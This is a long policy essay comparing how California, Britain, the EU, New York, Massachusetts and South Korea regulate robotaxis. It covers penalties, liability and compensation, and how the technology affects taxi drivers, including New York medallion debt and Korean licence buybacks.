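In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, then let it go because they had nobody to ticket. A state law passed the year before was supposed to deal with this. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, had promised that it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to Local News Matters' *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025).

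The law lets the police issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance, and the DMV's rules for these notices took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. An officer who sees a violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car was putting people in danger. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to do so.

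The notice carries "no specified penalties", according to the California State Assembly paper, whereas a person's ticket brings a fine and enough tickets bring a suspended licence. The Miami Herald quotes Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, as saying that notices go to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The department reviews each incident and decides what the company has to do about it. That is a reasonable way to get a fault fixed, but it leaves out the punishment that Ting's promise seemed to include.

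The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violations. The Assembly's paper found no clear way for an officer to check that a notice had arrived. It would be odd to ask a taxi driver to send his own speeding tickets to the authority that can take away his licence. A company has more to lose than a driver from hiding a violation, though, and after the Cruise case it could hardly expect the DMV to be lenient.

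Neither the police nor the DMV appears to have published a count of notices by early December 2026, so it is hard to say how much difference the notices have made. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that a Waymo car had tried to get around highway patrol cars in November. The highway patrol had not commented at the time of the report. The DMV used its power to restrict permits for its strongest action since July, the order that month barring Waymo from freeways.

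Before the April 2026 rules, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department didn't want to close the whole service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The new rules let it order such a cut, and it lists limits on location, speed and weather among its other options.

Robotaxi companies do receive some fines, including ordinary parking tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives the company's total in San Francisco from January 2025 to July 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. That is nearly five hours' pay for an average ride-hail driver and about six Waymo fares, which one car collects in a third of a day. Waymo got 2,038 of the tickets for stopping in spaces reserved for vehicles such as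 tour buses. That could mean fines of this size aren't enough to change where the company lets its cars stop, though Waymo says it is working on the problem.

Companies will also face larger fines for obstructing emergency crews. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. According to the California State Assembly, dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call. A firefighter can usually get a taxi driver to move by shouting. Companies now have to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a closed area within two minutes of an order.

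Governor Newsom signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and that it tightens the rules on operator support from 2028. These penalties are civil, and the version of the bill analysed in California State Senate's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) states that a violation is not a crime.

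### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the government will authorise it as self-driving. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must show that it is of good repute and can pay for its obligations. Because the company accepts responsibility in advance, nobody has to search for a culprit after each crash. This addresses at least part of what Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap.

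The legal responsibility of the person inside depends on whether the vehicle needs someone who can take over. Some vehicles, for example, will drive themselves on a motorway and hand control back at the exit. While the system is on, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. This immunity ends if the vehicle signals the person to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. Users-in-charge remain responsible for things other than driving, such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

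The immunity could matter a great deal to professional drivers. A lorry driver whose cab drives itself on the motorway would be a user-in-charge and could not take the blame for the software's mistakes. Vasquez would have had no such protection, because a vehicle that somebody has to watch is not self-driving under the Act. Safety operators in Britain can therefore still end up in the moral crumple zone.

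A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee it. The operator's duties include noticing when a vehicle is in trouble and dealing with breakdowns. One company could be both the authorised entity and the operator, as Waymo probably would be. If they are separate, the authorised entity is responsible when a car runs a red light, and the operator is responsible when a car sits broken down across a junction for an hour.

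Regulators can order either kind of company to correct a fault or compensate the people affected. They can also fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. If a robotaxi runs a red light, the Act treats this as a "traffic infraction", which means something that would be an offence if a person had been driving. An infraction can lead to any of these sanctions, but it is not a crime by the company.

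However, hiding safety information is a crime, and managers can go to prison for it. The maximum sentence is two years, or 14 if the false or missing information led to a death or serious injury. If Cruise had given British regulators the same incomplete account under this Act, prosecutors could have considered charging the people who prepared it, as well as the company, with an offence written for such cases, which is much closer to what a driver faces for lying to the police.

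The Act is less severe about the driving itself. A British driver who kills someone by driving dangerously can get life imprisonment. If a robotaxi drove the same way, its company would face regulatory sanctions, and could be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter only if senior managers had failed badly. This difference is partly reasonable, because the driver chose to drive dangerously, while an engineer who made an honest mistake two years earlier did not choose to endanger anyone in particular. But a taxi driver can also go to prison for a few seconds of carelessness that kills someone, even though he didn't choose to endanger anyone either.

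The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as America's NTSB does. Engineers may be more open with an investigator who isn't trying to prosecute them.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027 and allow pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026. It still had to decide many details, such as the size of the fines. But the Act already fixes the main safety standard. Ministers must set principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

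### Who pays the injured person

Britain settled compensation earlier, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the company that wrote the software. This part of the Act has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government lists as self-driving, and the government had listed none by the time Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

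The insurer-pays-first rule would often leave a victim better off than if a person had been driving. In *Mansfield v Weetabix*, a case from the 1990s, a lorry driver crashed into a shop because he was impaired by a medical condition he didn't know about. The Court of Appeal decided he had not been negligent, so the shop's owners got nothing. If a self-driving lorry had hit the shop because of an equally unforeseeable fault, the owners would only have had to show that it caused the accident while driving itself to be compensated.

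California has no rule like this. A victim there has to prove negligence or a defective product, or agree a settlement. The state requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages, while a private motorist needs only $30,000 of cover for each injured person. The woman dragged by Cruise's car probably received more compensation from the company than she could have from most motorists, and the driver who hit her first had disappeared.

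In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to products that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. Lawyers argued for years about whether the old rules, which date from 1985, covered software. The new ones clearly do, and a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a safety update. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if it probably was and the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively hard to prove the defect.

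This last change may matter most, because a cyclist who has to show why a neural network failed to detect her would need experts and access to the company's data, which few people can afford. The new rules shift much of that burden to the company, but they cover only compensation, not penalty points, fines or prison.

Under these rules, a taxi driver injured by a defective robotaxi can claim for lost earnings. But the rules exclude property used only for work, so if the robotaxi wrecks a taxi that he never uses privately, he has to claim for it under some other law. The rules also don't cover income that a driver loses because passengers switch to robotaxis.

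### A red light in San Francisco and London

Suppose a taxi driver goes through a red light, a police officer sees it, and nobody is hurt. A robotaxi then does the same thing at the same junction.

| | Taxi driver, San Francisco | Robotaxi, San Francisco | Taxi driver, London | Robotaxi, London, under the full 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | About $490 with court charges | None | Usually £100 | Possible, at the regulator's discretion |
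| Licence | One point; four in a year can bring a six-month suspension | Notice to the DMV, which may restrict the permit | Three points; 12 in three years usually bring a six-month ban | Regulator may suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| Insurance | May go up | Little change from one violation | Probably goes up | Little change from one violation |
| Job | At risk if it happens again | No particular person's job at risk | At risk if it happens again | No particular person's job at risk |

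One ticket will not ruin the San Francisco driver. He can usually take a course that hides the point from his insurer, though only once every 18 months. If he gets four tickets in a year, he pays nearly $2,000 in fines and may lose his licence for six months. If he clears $900 a week, the suspension would also cost him $23,400 in income, and if he rents his taxi, he might not get it back afterwards.

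Waymo faces no automatic penalty after four notices, or after any other number. The DMV decides the consequences, whereas a taxi driver knows in advance what penalty a fourth ticket will bring. The notices could lead to nothing, or they could lead to a software change in every car Waymo runs, while no number of tickets to one taxi driver could correct how other taxi drivers drive.

### Are companies held to a lower standard?

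Drivers who say that companies are punished more lightly are right about fines and criminal punishment. In California, a company pays nothing for a violation that costs a driver $490. In both California and Britain, a driver can go to prison for bad driving in circumstances where a company's managers would not.

Fining companies at the same rate would do little to change this. If Waymo's cars in California ran 1,000 red lights a year in front of police officers, ordinary fines would come to $490,000. At the average Bay Area fare, Waymo takes in that much from its half a million weekly rides in less than half a day. Equal fines might still be worth having out of respect for drivers, who could see that the same rule applied to their competitor.

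Companies can also point out that regulators can act against a whole fleet at once. The November freeway order shows how severe this can be. The latest incidents behind it involved only four cars, three in the construction closure and one that tried to get past the highway patrol, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). If four taxi drivers had done these things, they would have got four tickets, and every other taxi driver in the state could have kept using the freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the order covered Waymo's entire California fleet, although the company stressed that nobody had been hurt in the closure.

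This is fair because the cars share their software. One taxi driver ignoring a closure is little evidence of how other drivers would behave, but three robotaxis entering the same closure suggest that the rest would have too.

Acting against the whole fleet only helps if the fault then gets fixed. After the construction-zone incidents in May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to deal with the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall changed every car at once, but evidently not enough, because by November they were driving into closures again. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that its correction works before the restriction ends, which is stricter than anything a driver faces after paying a ticket.

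Companies also have to explain more than drivers do. An American driver who may have committed a crime can refuse to answer questions under the Fifth Amendment, but a company has no such right. Taxi drivers don't have to report how often they brake late, while California now requires companies to report regularly on crashes, stranded cars and system failures, and the DMV can ask them for video of a violation.

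Deciding how many violations should lead to a company losing its permit is harder. A full-time driver who provides 80 rides a week completes about 4,000 a year, so the four points in a year that can lead to suspension equal one point per 1,000 rides. At that rate, Waymo, which provides roughly 357,000 rides a week in California, would face suspension only if it received more than 350 notices a week. That threshold would be far too lenient, because the points system is meant to remove the worst drivers, and a city would not want a whole fleet that drove only slightly better than they do. Britain's comparison with careful and competent drivers is a more sensible place to start.

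California could treat companies more like drivers by publishing how many notices each company has received and the rate of notices per million miles at which it will restrict a fleet. Companies would then know the consequences in advance, as drivers do, and drivers could check whether the DMV had applied them. Now the DMV decides case by case, and a company can negotiate with it in a way that a taxi driver with four points cannot.

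The threat of suspension may also weaken as robotaxis spread. When Cruise lost its permits in 2023, San Francisco still had thousands of taxi and ride-hail drivers, and few passengers were stranded. If robotaxis had already replaced most of those drivers, suspending the largest robotaxi company would leave much of the city without a ride, so the DMV would have a strong reason not to.

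## Immigrant drivers, debt and robotaxi permits in New York and Boston

Neither New York nor Boston had let robotaxis carry paying passengers by early December 2026, so suspending Waymo would not strand riders there. Drivers in both cities have campaigned against allowing paid robotaxi rides. Most of New York's drivers are immigrants, and some are still repaying loans for taxi licences that lost most of their value after Uber and Lyft arrived.

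### Who would lose the work

The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich profiled New York's app drivers in a 2018 study for the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. About nine in ten were immigrants, compared with a little under half of the city's workforce. Only one in six had a four-year degree. The median driver made $14.25 an hour after expenses, less than the $15 minimum wage that large employers in the city had to pay from the end of that year. Two in five drivers had incomes low enough to qualify for Medicaid, a public health insurance program. The city set a minimum pay rate for app drivers in 2019, so earnings have probably improved since.

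Immigrants often face circumstances that make losing driving work harder, although being born abroad doesn't in itself make the loss worse. An accountant who trained in Bangladesh may be driving because New York employers don't recognise the qualification, and that obstacle will still be there when the driving work ends. About four in five of the drivers in Parrott and Reich's study had acquired a car to drive for a living, so they had payments to keep up. Drivers who aren't citizens can't vote against a politician who ignores them. And where many people in a community drive, the friends and cousins who might have lent a driver money would lose income at the same time.

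*Stick Shift*, a 2017 report from the Center for Global Policy Solutions, found that driving jobs employed about 4.2% of Black workers, 3.3% of Hispanic workers and 2.5% of white workers nationally. If automation eliminated a tenth of each group's driving jobs, about 420 of every 100,000 Black workers would lose their jobs, compared with 250 of every 100,000 white workers. White workers would still lose the most jobs in total, because there are more of them. Drivers also tend to be older. The median age of truckers is in the mid-to-late 40s, compared with about 42 for all workers.

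Heavy-truck drivers make up an unusually large share of workers in states such as Arkansas, Nebraska, Iowa and North Dakota, while taxi and ride-hail work is mostly in big cities. A robotaxi permit in New York would therefore affect quite different people from a driverless-truck permit in Nebraska.

### How a medallion became a debt

In most of Manhattan, only taxis with a medallion may pick up passengers who hail them on the street, and New York has about 13,500 medallions. One cost roughly $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014. At 4%, a buyer who borrowed $1 million would have paid $40,000 a year in interest alone. That is more than many drivers took home, so buying at that price made sense only if medallion prices kept rising.

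In a 2019 investigation for *The New York Times*, Brian Rosenthal blamed reckless lending for much of the rise in medallion prices. Lenders offered large loans with little or no money down, and many borrowers paid only the interest. One borrower, Mohammed Hoque, an immigrant from Bangladesh, earned about $30,000 in the year he signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. The city also encouraged buyers by advertising medallions as "better than the stock market", and it made more than $855 million from selling them and taxing private sales.

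Uber started in New York in 2011, and by 2018 there were several times as many app cars as yellow taxis. By then, medallion prices had fallen below $200,000. Rosenthal's evidence suggests that prices would have crashed eventually even without Uber, though probably not as far, since the apps also took many of the fares that owners needed to pay their loans.

Suppose a driver bought a medallion for $800,000 in 2013 with $80,000 of savings and a $720,000 interest-only loan at 4%. The interest would be $2,400 a month.

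| | Medallion's value | Loan | Left after selling and repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2013 | $800,000 | $720,000 | $80,000 |
| Peak, 2014 | $1,000,000 | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| After the collapse | $150,000 | $720,000 | −$570,000 |

Many lenders required a personal guarantee, which let them pursue a borrower's savings and home as well as the medallion. Without one, she could hand over the medallion and lose only her $80,000. Many of the loans also fell due in full after a few years. Lenders had routinely renewed them while prices rose, but became much less willing once a medallion was worth less than the loan. If her lender refused to renew, she would have to repay $570,000 that she did not have. Drivers who bought cheaply in the 1990s could face the same problem if they had borrowed against the rising price to buy a house or pay for college.

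In March 2021 the city announced a $65 million relief fund that offered owners $20,000 grants to help them renegotiate their loans. Each grant was less than 3% of the debt in the example. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, called for much more, and its members camped outside City Hall that autumn and held a 15-day hunger strike. Zohran Mamdani, then a member of the state assembly, joined the strike. On 3 November the city reached an agreement with Marblegate, the largest holder of medallion loans.

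Marblegate agreed to cut each eligible loan to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the remaining $170,000. The original terms were 5% interest over 20 years, which comes to $1,122 a month. Interest rates rose before the programme started in 2022, and the final terms were 7.3% over 25 years, or $1,234 a month.

In the example, the driver's monthly payments would fall by about half and would now pay off the loan. She would still pay about $370,000 over 25 years for a medallion worth perhaps $150,000. The agreement rescued owners with loans like hers but did little for those who had already gone bankrupt or given up their medallions.

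These loans run until about 2047, so robotaxis could easily arrive before owners have finished paying. After ten years, an owner who has made every payment still owes about $135,000. If robotaxis had made medallions nearly worthless by then and 1,000 owners defaulted, the city's guarantee could cost it up to $135 million. New York therefore has a financial stake in how robotaxis affect taxi drivers' incomes.

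Medallion owners also have a stronger claim on the city than ride-hail drivers do, based on what Rawls called legitimate expectations. The city itself had advertised and sold the medallions, although buyers took a business risk and some were speculators who owned dozens. A government might act on such a claim by buying back taxi licences, as South Korea has done.

### New York withdraws its proposal

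In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services in New York State outside New York City. Drivers in Queens still had reason to worry, because a successful service in a nearby suburb would have made it harder to keep robotaxis out of the city. Hochul withdrew the proposal in February after her office concluded that it did not have enough support, including in the legislature.

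*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's failure in the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. The mayor is now Mamdani, who joined the hunger strike in 2021. Companies need approval from both the city and the state to test driverless technology there, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). Waymo got a six-month city permit in 2025 for tests with a person behind the wheel. Tesla brought some of its Cybercabs to the city in 2026 without telling the transportation department, which later said that Tesla didn't need a permit because a driver was supervising each car.

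The companies have more money than the drivers, but Waymo has not yet got what it wants. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group backed by Uber, spent $12.7 million, nearly all on advertising and similar costs, to support changes to car insurance law. Most of those changes passed. A government watchdog told Jefferson that whoever spends the most and earliest in Albany tends to win. The two campaigns fit that pattern, but they don't show whether Waymo lost because it spent less or because its proposal was more unpopular.

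Waymo is again trying to promote self-driving cars in New York State, this time through a group it backs that launched in September and counts among its supporters Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the city council, and Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Quinn argues that driverless cabs are safer for vulnerable women (Ramsay, 2026, *Early Addition*). No change in the law appears close.

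### Massachusetts drops its proposal before publishing it

The dispute in Massachusetts began in 2025. In June, the Teamsters asked legislators to pass a bill requiring a human operator in every automated vehicle and to reject a rival bill that the Teamsters (2025) described as sponsored by Waymo. On one day in July, unions rallied against driverless cars and a Boston City Council committee held a four-hour hearing on them. GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025) reports that city officials' comments that day ranged from sceptical to hostile. A Waymo representative told councillors that people would not lose their jobs overnight and that the industry would add other kinds of work over the next decade.

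In October 2025, councillors considered an ordinance that would keep robotaxis out of Boston until the city had studied their effect on ride-hail drivers' employment. According to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025), every car would still need a human safety operator after the study. Companies therefore could not run a driverless service even if the study found that few drivers would lose their income. Councillors would have decided on the main restriction before seeing the results, whereas California's Teamsters are suing for a study that might change what the state does.

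Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* argues that unions are trying to stop robotaxis rather than regulate them. It cites San Francisco, where the Board of Supervisors rejected a 44-space Waymo parking garage in 2023 after an appeal by a retired Teamster who feared that Waymo would later use the site for automated deliveries. The Boston ordinance, which the council does not seem to have adopted, supports this reading because a taxi with a paid operator on board saves little or no labour.

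*Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (The Boston Globe, 2025) reports that Darlene Lombos, who leads the Greater Boston Labor Council, said about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters would be displaced. Unions often cite the 70,000 figure, but it is roughly the number of people who drive for the apps in Massachusetts, many of them part-time. The state counted about 81 million app rides in 2018, or 1.56 million a week. If the number is similar now, about 19,500 drivers could cover it by each providing 80 rides a week. Robotaxis providing 125 rides a week each would need a fleet of about 12,500, three times Waymo's entire national fleet in October 2026. The 70,000 drivers could therefore lose some income over many years, but most would not lose a full-time living.

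Massachusetts voters approved a measure in 2024 that allowed app drivers to unionise, and the state certified the App Drivers Union on 22 May 2026. Four days later, Governor Maura Healey celebrated with labour leaders on the State House steps, according to her office's *Governor Healey, Labor Leaders Celebrate Establishment of First Rideshare Drivers’ Union* (2026).

Healey's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, had been discussing a quite different plan with labour leaders that spring. A provision in an economic development bill would have let companies such as Waymo run driverless cars in the state. Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*, reports that the leaders rejected the plan in meetings in April and May, saying that it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. The bill went ahead without the provision,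 and neither chamber of the legislature added one.

Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives most of the credit to the App Drivers Union. But the union had not been certified when most of these meetings took place, and the established unions had their own objections. Mark Fagan, a transport specialist at Harvard, pointed out that unions are a large voting bloc. Drivers who can't vote may therefore have gained influence through union members who can.

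Massachusetts officials consulted workers' representatives before publishing a plan and then changed it, so these workers got the kind of hearing that the North Carolina drivers feared they would not get. But the public learned of the decision from the press in late November, months after the administration had made it. A blind passenger who wanted robotaxis had no published proposal to support. Procedural justice requires a hearing for people like her as well as for drivers, and she did not get one because the officials met privately with labour leaders.

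In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, across the river from Boston, and several groups warned the city's Transportation Committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). Waymo had announced in February that it was returning to Boston to prepare for a future service, and in August one of its cars was on Tremont Street with a person in the driver's seat. *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026) reports that a group led by Jamey Tesler, a former state transportation secretary, wants Massachusetts to put its transport department in charge of overseeing driverless cars now, before they become common.

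### Why Uber sided with a union

Uber has also been trying to slow Waymo down. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) summarises *Financial Times* reporting that Uber wants lawmakers in places such as New Jersey and Washington, DC, to require a "hybrid network", in which any company offering robotaxi rides must also offer rides with human drivers. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed a three-year pilot in which people would have to drive at least 85% of each company's rides.

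Under that rule, a company that wanted to provide 10,000 robotaxi rides a week would also need about 57,000 rides with human drivers, which is full-time work for about 700 people. Waymo has no such drivers, so it would have to recruit them or offer its cars through a company that already has them, most obviously Uber. Robotaxis provide less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, so Uber could increase that share thirtyfold and still comply.

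The rule would protect drivers while it lasted, but it would do more to protect Uber's position as the intermediary between passengers and robotaxi companies. Uber probably does not plan to rely on human drivers forever. One of its former executives told the *Financial Times*, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," and the company has invested more than $10 billion in vehicles and stakes in automated-driving companies.

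The alliance is also loose. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said only that Uber and labour have sometimes been on the same side and that their pressure has helped delay robotaxis. He isn't counting on Uber's support to last. His union helped organise the App Drivers Union in Massachusetts, which must now bargain with Uber over pay. Drivers can reasonably accept Uber's help as long as they use the three years to win something that would outlast the pilot, such as a transition fund.

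### How much safer, and compared with whom?

The main argument against this delay is that robotaxis prevent injuries. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in general. But a robotaxi service mostly replaces rides driven by professionals, who may crash less often per mile than other drivers.

A Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, made that narrower comparison. It reported in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, but retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that, in the corrected comparison, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Schwartz is a leading sceptic of the technology, so he had little reason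 to favour it. However, Waymo's driverless miles come from cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco, and its cars might do better or worse in New York's traffic and snow.

These are rates per mile, so the benefit to a city also depends on how far the cars drive. A fleet with 62% fewer injury crashes per mile would have as many injury crashes as the cars it replaced if it drove 2.6 times as far (1/0.38 ≈ 2.6). That is unlikely if robotaxis only take over existing taxi trips, but more plausible if they also attract subway riders and drive empty between fares.

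About 250 people died in New York's traffic in 2024. If for-hire vehicles were involved in 30 of those deaths and robotaxis replaced a fifth of their driving, that fifth would account for six deaths a year. An 87% reduction would prevent about five of them, along with many serious injuries, so a five-year delay would lead to about 25 more deaths. That is a strong reason not to ban robotaxis, although far fewer lives are at stake than if robotaxis replaced all driving in the city.

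Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Waymo at Boston's October 2025 hearing because an automated driver is never drunk. But a robotaxi prevents drunk driving only when its passenger would otherwise have driven drunk, and that person can already call an Uber. Robotaxis would help more if they were cheaper than Ubers or easier to get late at night.

### Who gets the better service

Some disabled passengers would benefit from robotaxis, which have no driver who might refuse a guide dog. In 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers had refused passengers with guide dogs or folding wheelchairs. But passengers who stay in their wheelchairs during the ride could have fewer cars to choose from if today's robotaxis replaced yellow taxis. New York has committed to making half of its yellow taxis wheelchair-accessible, while Waymo has generally sent a human-driven van to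 passengers who need an accessible vehicle.

Robotaxis could also reduce racial discrimination against passengers. In a 2016 study, Yanbo Ge, Christopher Knittel and colleagues had research assistants order nearly 1,500 rides in Boston and Seattle. Uber drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Robotaxis could end that kind of cancellation, which would benefit many Black and immigrant passengers, including some who live in the same neighbourhoods as the drivers.

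A company can still neglect a whole neighbourhood by leaving it out of the service area. When New York introduced green taxis for the outer boroughs in 2013, about 95% of yellow-taxi pickups were in central Manhattan or at the airports. Waymo tested its cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, not in the parts of Queens and the Bronx where many drivers live. A permit could require service in those areas, but Hochul's proposal excluded New York City.

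People outside the industry have similar worries about who would benefit. Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 pedestrians and car drivers in Queensland, Australia, for *Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Transport Injustices*. One pedestrian hoped that automated cars would go to disabled people, but expected them to go to "rich people who already have lots of money". Robotaxis avoid part of this problem because passengers pay by the ride instead of buying a car, but at Waymo's Bay Area fares they are still an expensive way to get to work.

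Even when the benefits reach a driver's neighbourhood, they are unlikely to make up for the driver's loss. If robotaxis eventually cut the price of a ride by $5, a driver's household that takes one ride a month would save $60 a year. If the driver loses 10% of a $40,000 income, the household would have to take 800 rides a year to recover the $4,000. Safer streets are worth more to the family than cheaper rides, but they are worth just as much to neighbours who have lost no income.

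### Do the benefits justify uncompensated losses?

Saving five lives a year may matter more than anybody's income. That is a reason to let robotaxis operate, but it has little to do with who should bear the cost, since a city can issue permits and compensate drivers at the same time. The safety argument counts against compensation only if paying for it would slow robotaxis down.

A small charge would probably not reduce robotaxi use much. Atlanta drivers have proposed a fee of up to $1 a ride, which is about 5% of Waymo's average Bay Area fare. If Waymo passed on the whole fee and each 1% rise in price reduced rides by 1% to 2%, it would lose 5% to 10% of its rides. In the New York example, where robotaxis prevent about five deaths a year, a 10% loss of rides would mean about one more death every two years. A city could avoid much of this harm by paying for the fund from general taxes, which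 would also make sense because everyone who uses the streets benefits when they are safer.

The unions' demands would sacrifice much more safety. A permanent requirement for a human operator would make robotaxis too expensive to spread, so a city would give up most of the lives robotaxis could save to protect drivers' work. A temporary limit on the number of robotaxis is easier to defend because it gives drivers time to finish paying for a car or find other work. The length of the limit should depend on how long that takes, and a New York taxi owner with payments due until 2047 would need help with the loan as well as more time.

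## South Korea's taxi licences and the question of compensation

South Korea is arguing about compensation while a Seoul taxi licence still sells for about 100 million won (roughly $71,000) and robotaxis have taken almost no fares. New York, by contrast, helped medallion owners with their debts only after prices had collapsed. *Seoul doubles late-night autonomous taxi fleet in Gangnam* (Lee, 2026) reports that Seoul increased its night-time fleet of automated taxis from seven to 19 in August. The service had provided 15,140 rides in nearly two years, about as many as Waymo provides in five hours.

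The Chinese company Pony.ai and a Korean partner plan to bring 200 driverless taxis to South Korea by 2028, according to *Pony.ai to bring 200 Level 4 robotaxis to Korea by 2028* (Lee, 2026). The government wants paid driverless taxis in the city of Gwangju in the same year, but 이데일리's *운전기사 없는 택시…2028년 광주서 유료 운행 추진* (2026) reports that the government has not yet decided what role the existing taxi industry will play.

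### Why a licence costs 100 million won

South Korea has about 250,000 taxis. Individuals own some 160,000 of the licences and mostly drive the taxis themselves, while companies hold the rest and employ drivers. The government has capped the number of taxis since 2004, so a newcomer usually has to buy a licence from someone who is leaving. The average licence in Seoul cost 106.23 million won in July 2024, according to Robert Atkinson and Sejin Kim of the American think tank ITIF, writing in The Korea Times (2026).

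The cap on licences varies from place to place. Hwaseong, a city south of Seoul, is issuing 63 new individual licences in 2026 because residents have trouble finding a taxi, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hwaseong to Supply 63 New Individual Taxi Licenses to Ease Transportation Inconvenience* (2026). Other local governments pay owners to give up their licences.

Taxi drivers have fought newcomers before. In early 2019 two drivers took their own lives in protest against a carpool service from Kakao, which runs the country's main taxi app. The government and parliament then brought taxi groups and app companies together to reach an agreement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Franchise Taxi Activation' to Solve Taxi Problems*. In March 2020 parliament passed a legal change that effectively shut down Tada, a service that sent passengers a rental van with a driver.

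### Buybacks and the levy on platforms

The same change in the law created a permit that lets companies carry passengers in their own cars without taxi licences. In return, the companies pay into a fund for the taxi industry. Yoo's *Platform and Taxi Industry to Implement Innovative Win-Win Measures* lists three ways to pay: 5% of sales, 800 won a trip, or 400,000 won a month for each vehicle. The fund can pay for retiring older owners' licences, passing them to younger drivers or improving working conditions.

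Companies can choose the cheapest option, so few would pay as much as 800 won a trip. On a 10,000-won fare, the 5% contribution is only 500 won. A company whose robotaxis matched Waymo's average of 18 rides a day could instead pay the monthly fee, or about 730 won a ride. Smaller companies can pay less. Those with 200 to 299 vehicles pay half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Become the 'Second Tada,' 5% Revenue Contribution Required*, although the ministry's draft decree limited such discounts to small firms no more than seven years old (Yoo, in *Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport Announces Legislative Notice*).

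Few companies have paid into the fund. Nearly two years after the law passed, the market had reorganised around franchised taxis, which already have licences, and start-ups found it hard to enter (The Asia Business Daily's *Promised to Create More Tada Services... Reality Is a 'KakaoTaxi Kingdom'*). Recent local schemes have offered owners 95 to 110 million won per licence, close to the market price, but there is little money to buy many licences.

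In September 2025 the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, proposed a much larger version. The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Taxis Blocked by Regulations, Lagging Far Behind US and China* describes a plan in which the government would loosen the cap to let robotaxis in, and a fund would buy and cancel individual licences at a price their owners would accept. The Bank expects the fund to receive more money as platform companies grow, and suggests starting in small and medium-sized cities, where the fund could be smaller.

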